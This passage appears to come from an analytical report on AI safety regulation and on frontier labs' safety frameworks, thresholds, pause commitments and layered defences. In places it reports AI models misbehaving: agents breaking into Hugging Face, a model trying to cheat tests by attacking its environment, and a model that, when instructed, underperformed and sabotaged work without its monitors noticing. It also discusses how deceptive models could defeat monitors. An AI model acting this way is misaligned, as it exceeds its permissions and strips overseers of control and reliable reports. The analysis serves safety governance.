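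Congress has passed none of these bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) blamed a lack of consensus and Trump's opposition to regulation. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a new Congress under Democratic control.

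| Measure | Standard | Burden of proof | Number limiting the risk? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Reasonable care (earlier, reasonable assurance); no release with an unreasonable risk | Developer writes a plan; the state must prove a violation | No | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The state must prove a violation | No; companies choose their thresholds | In force |
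| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | No deployment with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The state must prove a violation | No | Replaced by the amended version |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The state must prove a violation | No | Applies from January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Developer satisfies a verifier; the Secretary must justify a suspension | No, but verifiers must consider probability | Pending; Trahan has a revised version |
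| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Developer | None reported | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Standards set by the government | Developer must meet them; the Secretary can block release | None reported; CAISI could require limits on the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft |
| S. 2938 | Federal testing | Government estimates the likelihood of incidents | No | Pending |
| White House testing framework | Not public | Unclear | Not public | Operating, officially voluntary |
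| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Companies, to their auditors | None announced | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December |

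## How have AI companies responded?

American and European rules now push the largest AI developers to write safety frameworks, but each company still decides how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind agree with the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that a developer should have good evidence of safety before it releases a very powerful model, but none has accepted a numerical limit on the chance of disaster. Instead, they promise extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. Anthropic and Google DeepMind add that the science is too immature for exact answers. Four of the nine companies in FLI's 2026 Index have published no safety framework and have in effect ignored FLI's demand.

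Anthropic comes closest to accepting FLI's aim. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. FLI wants much the same, but Anthropic presents this as the best eventual arrangement. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and one senior member of staff judge whether the company's arguments are adequate.

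### Thresholds in place of a limit

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless its developer added safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such thresholds among the features shared by the policies of twelve companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

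OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a typical example, sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and research that improves AI itself. A model is High in biology if it could help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then add safeguards before releasing it. A model is Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological weapon without human help. OpenAI then needs safeguards even while developing the model.

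An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and advises on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The chief executive, or someone they pick, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

A company can use a threshold to decide when to act, but with a limit on risk it could also judge whether it had done enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model crosses the High threshold in biology and its developer adds filters that stop 99 per cent of requests for help with weapons. If 1,000 people a year try to misuse the model, ten get past the filters. If one in 1,000 of those succeeds in a mass attack, the risk of an attack is about one in 100 a year. If the model becomes more popular and 10,000 people try, the risk rises to nearly one in ten. The model would still be on the same side of the threshold, because its abilities and the filters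 have not changed.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) partly addresses this problem, because the company considers how widely it will release a model. The framework defines its main misuse thresholds by "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm includes a probability, so the definition nearly requires a number, but Google DeepMind doesn't give one.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
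|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Standard of safety | A "strong argument", recommended for the whole industry | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Remaining risk is at an "acceptable level" |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a deputy | An internal "governance function" |
| Effect of rivals' behaviour | Promises to delay apply only in certain competitive situations | OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model | Rivals' weaker safeguards can make a release more acceptable |
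| Limit on the probability of disaster | None | None | None |

Google DeepMind also requires a safety case, an argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, when a model reaches one of the company's critical thresholds. The company needs the safety case before releasing the model or using it internally for especially risky work, but not to continue developing it. This would be too late for Aguirre, who wants a guarantee before development.

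The frameworks do contain some numbers. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This specifies the size of a disaster but not its likelihood. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One way to reach it is for the pace of progress to double, so that effective computing power that had been growing ninefold a year would grow 81-fold. This number concerns only the speed of progress, yet Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

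### Why they give no number

Google DeepMind writes that "our assessments will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science of assessing AI risk is still developing. It wants safeguards to be in proportion to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". A fixed limit would leave less room for that balancing.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for a sixfold safety margin between a model and the next dangerous threshold. A year later, the company reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that its methods could not predict the margin with confidence. It dropped the requirement. Anthropic (2026) still includes a note from that time on its page of policy updates, in which it concedes that "in the future, quantitative predictions may become necessary".

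Anthropic (2026) said in February that it could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk from its models was low, because they passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, since a terrorist also needs laboratory skills. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

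Anthropic is equally cautious about AI that might sabotage the people overseeing it. It expects to make a strong argument that its models will not do this, but it refuses to guarantee it, because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". FLI's allies share this worry, and they disagree with Anthropic mainly about who should bear the consequences of the uncertainty. They conclude that a company in this position should not build the system, while Anthropic concludes that it should keep its promises flexible.

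### The retreat from promises to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a commitment that resembled a risk limit but had no number attached. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

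The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are now recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could largely automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it:

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
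- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is probably when a company would lose the most by pausing. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April it added that it remains free to pause.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had been slow to act, and one company could not meet the highest standards by itself. The research organisation RAND, for example, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. It also argued that if a careful developer paused while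 others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

This last argument depends on a comparison that Anthropic does not quantify. A pause stops a company's own contribution to the risk from growing, so it makes the world less safe only if it increases the risk from other companies by more, perhaps because customers and researchers move to a reckless competitor. That could happen, but any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and most probably do. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had "not yet arisen".

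According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Reviewers for FLI's 2026 Index said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell accused companies of planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

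Russell's charge is harsher than the companies' own wording, but it has some basis. Anthropic promises to admit when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. This promise would be unnecessary if Anthropic intended to withhold every such model. OpenAI's equivalent clause, from April 2025, allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, but only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

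### A pause without a promise

FLI stopped collecting evidence for the Index on 3 June 2026, so the reviewers could not consider what OpenAI did that summer. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published by OpenAI, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

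Meanwhile, OpenAI had a second reason for caution. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that a new model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of such a model until it had specified good enough safeguards. It paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security rules and continued the rest. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and released the model two days later.

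OpenAI slowed down without a law or a numerical limit requiring it to. But it also decided for itself when to stop, what evidence it needed and when to start again, and it released Astra 27 days after it began to suspect that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that the company's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" but does not state how much risk remained.

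The evidence it offered was mostly test results. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking puzzles and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding computer system. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did.

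That is a large improvement, but finding no failures in a test puts only a loose upper limit on the failure rate, and only in conditions like those tested. OpenAI later gave a similar warning in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, writing that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### The case for layers

Developers argue that they can manage without a guarantee because several imperfect defences can together make a model safe enough, and mistakes with today's systems will teach them how to handle stronger ones. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, made this case in his 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers*. He argued that developers may not know how to align a powerful AI on the first attempt, but they can build many ways to notice that it has gone wrong, and then go back and correct the training. The title compares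 these safeguards to the bumpers along a bowling lane, which let a bowler aim imperfectly.

Google DeepMind set out a similar plan the same year in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The company would first try to train a model to behave well, then use monitoring and restricted access to limit the damage if the training failed. The plan assumes that AI will improve without very large sudden jumps, so methods tested on one generation will remain useful for the next.

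OpenAI now relies on three kinds of safeguard: alignment training, monitoring, and security measures that restrict what a model can reach. For monitoring, simple detectors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and check what it has done. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

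In 2024, Anthropic planned four layers of defense against misuse. It would control who had access, filter requests and answers in real time, review them more thoroughly afterwards, and fix any weakness that attackers found.

Layered defenses can look very strong in theory. If each of four layers misses one attack in 100, and the failures are independent, all four will miss one attack in 100 million. Russell's limit is also one in 100 million, but per year rather than per attack. A model that faced a million attacks a year would have about a one in 100 chance of failing at least once that year.

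### When layers fail together

The advocates' reply is that the calculation works only if the layers fail independently. The correct formula for two layers is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

Suppose a chatbot has been trained to refuse requests for help with weapons, and a separate filter checks its answers. Each misses one malicious request in 100. If their failures are independent, one request in 10,000 gets through. But suppose attackers usually fool the chatbot by disguising the request as a question about medicine, and half the disguises that fool the chatbot also fool the filter. Then one request in 200 gets through, 50 times as many. Each layer can still stop 99 per cent of attacks when tested separately, so the developer will discover the problem only by testing them together.

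The error is much larger with four layers. If every layer after the first misses half of what reaches it, one attack in 800 gets through instead of one in 100 million.

The extra layers are still worth having, since one in 800 is better than one in 100. But an AI trying to escape control could defeat several defences for the same reason. A model clever enough to hide bad intentions during alignment training may also be able to hide them from a monitor. The developer therefore needs to know how well the monitor works on a deceptive model, and it can't learn that from tests on an honest one.

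OpenAI's framework suggests that testers train an agent to be as hostile as they like, then check whether the monitors catch it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI also found that Astra was better behaved than Sol but harder to monitor. A calculation that treated good behaviour and monitoring as fixed, independent layers would have missed that one weakened as the other strengthened.

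The problem may get worse, because OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, "including defending against other models". If the defending model and the model it defends against learned from similar data, they may share blind spots. A sealed computing environment is a more independent layer because it does not rely on a model's judgement. It is also the part of the system that engineers have the best chance of formally verifying. A layer also protects only the systems it is applied to. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but it had not applied its monitoring to every research run in which models could use tools.

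Bowman's approach and Google DeepMind's both depend on learning from mistakes, which is possible only if people survive the first serious failures and those failures are small enough to correct. The Hugging Face incident was small enough, and it led OpenAI to improve its defences. Nobody can tell from this incident whether the first failure of a much more capable system would be correctable too.

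### Percentages from executives, words from companies

Some company leaders have publicly estimated the risk from AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a conference in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has repeatedly put the chance of a terrible outcome at 10 to 20 per cent. Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade.

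No such figure appears in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European rules. In it, OpenAI states that it does "estimate the severity and probability of harm" for risks including loss of control, but it publishes three tiers described in words rather than numbers. In the highest tier, monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

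Anthropic goes a little further. It now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which its website says "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Its policy requires an overall assessment of risk and an explanation of why the benefits justify that risk, but not a numerical estimate. In February 2026, Anthropic also published a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work in a way that later led to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible.

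Amodei's 25 per cent covered everything that might go wrong with AI, including future systems and other companies' products, while the report covered one kind of harm from one model, so the two don't contradict each other. Still, "very low" could mean one in 1,000 or one in a million, and a regulator might refuse to license the model at the first figure but license it at the second. An executive's percentage is clearer, but it comes without a calculation to check. FLI wants a number with the reasoning attached, and Anthropic's reports would be a natural place to publish one.

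### Replies to the Index

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai completed FLI's survey for the 2026 Index, though doing so commits them to very little. Axios reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and took the turnout as a sign that the companies cared. The number of replies has grown since the first edition but not since December 2025.

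Mistral, which came last, replied to Axios instead, complaining that the Index penalised companies that release open models. It said that businesses using its models can adapt them and add whatever safety controls they need, and it saw a danger in a few companies deciding "behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Mistral did not mention a limit on risk, which would be particularly hard for it to meet because it cannot control which safeguards people add to or remove from a published model, or withdraw copies they have already downloaded.
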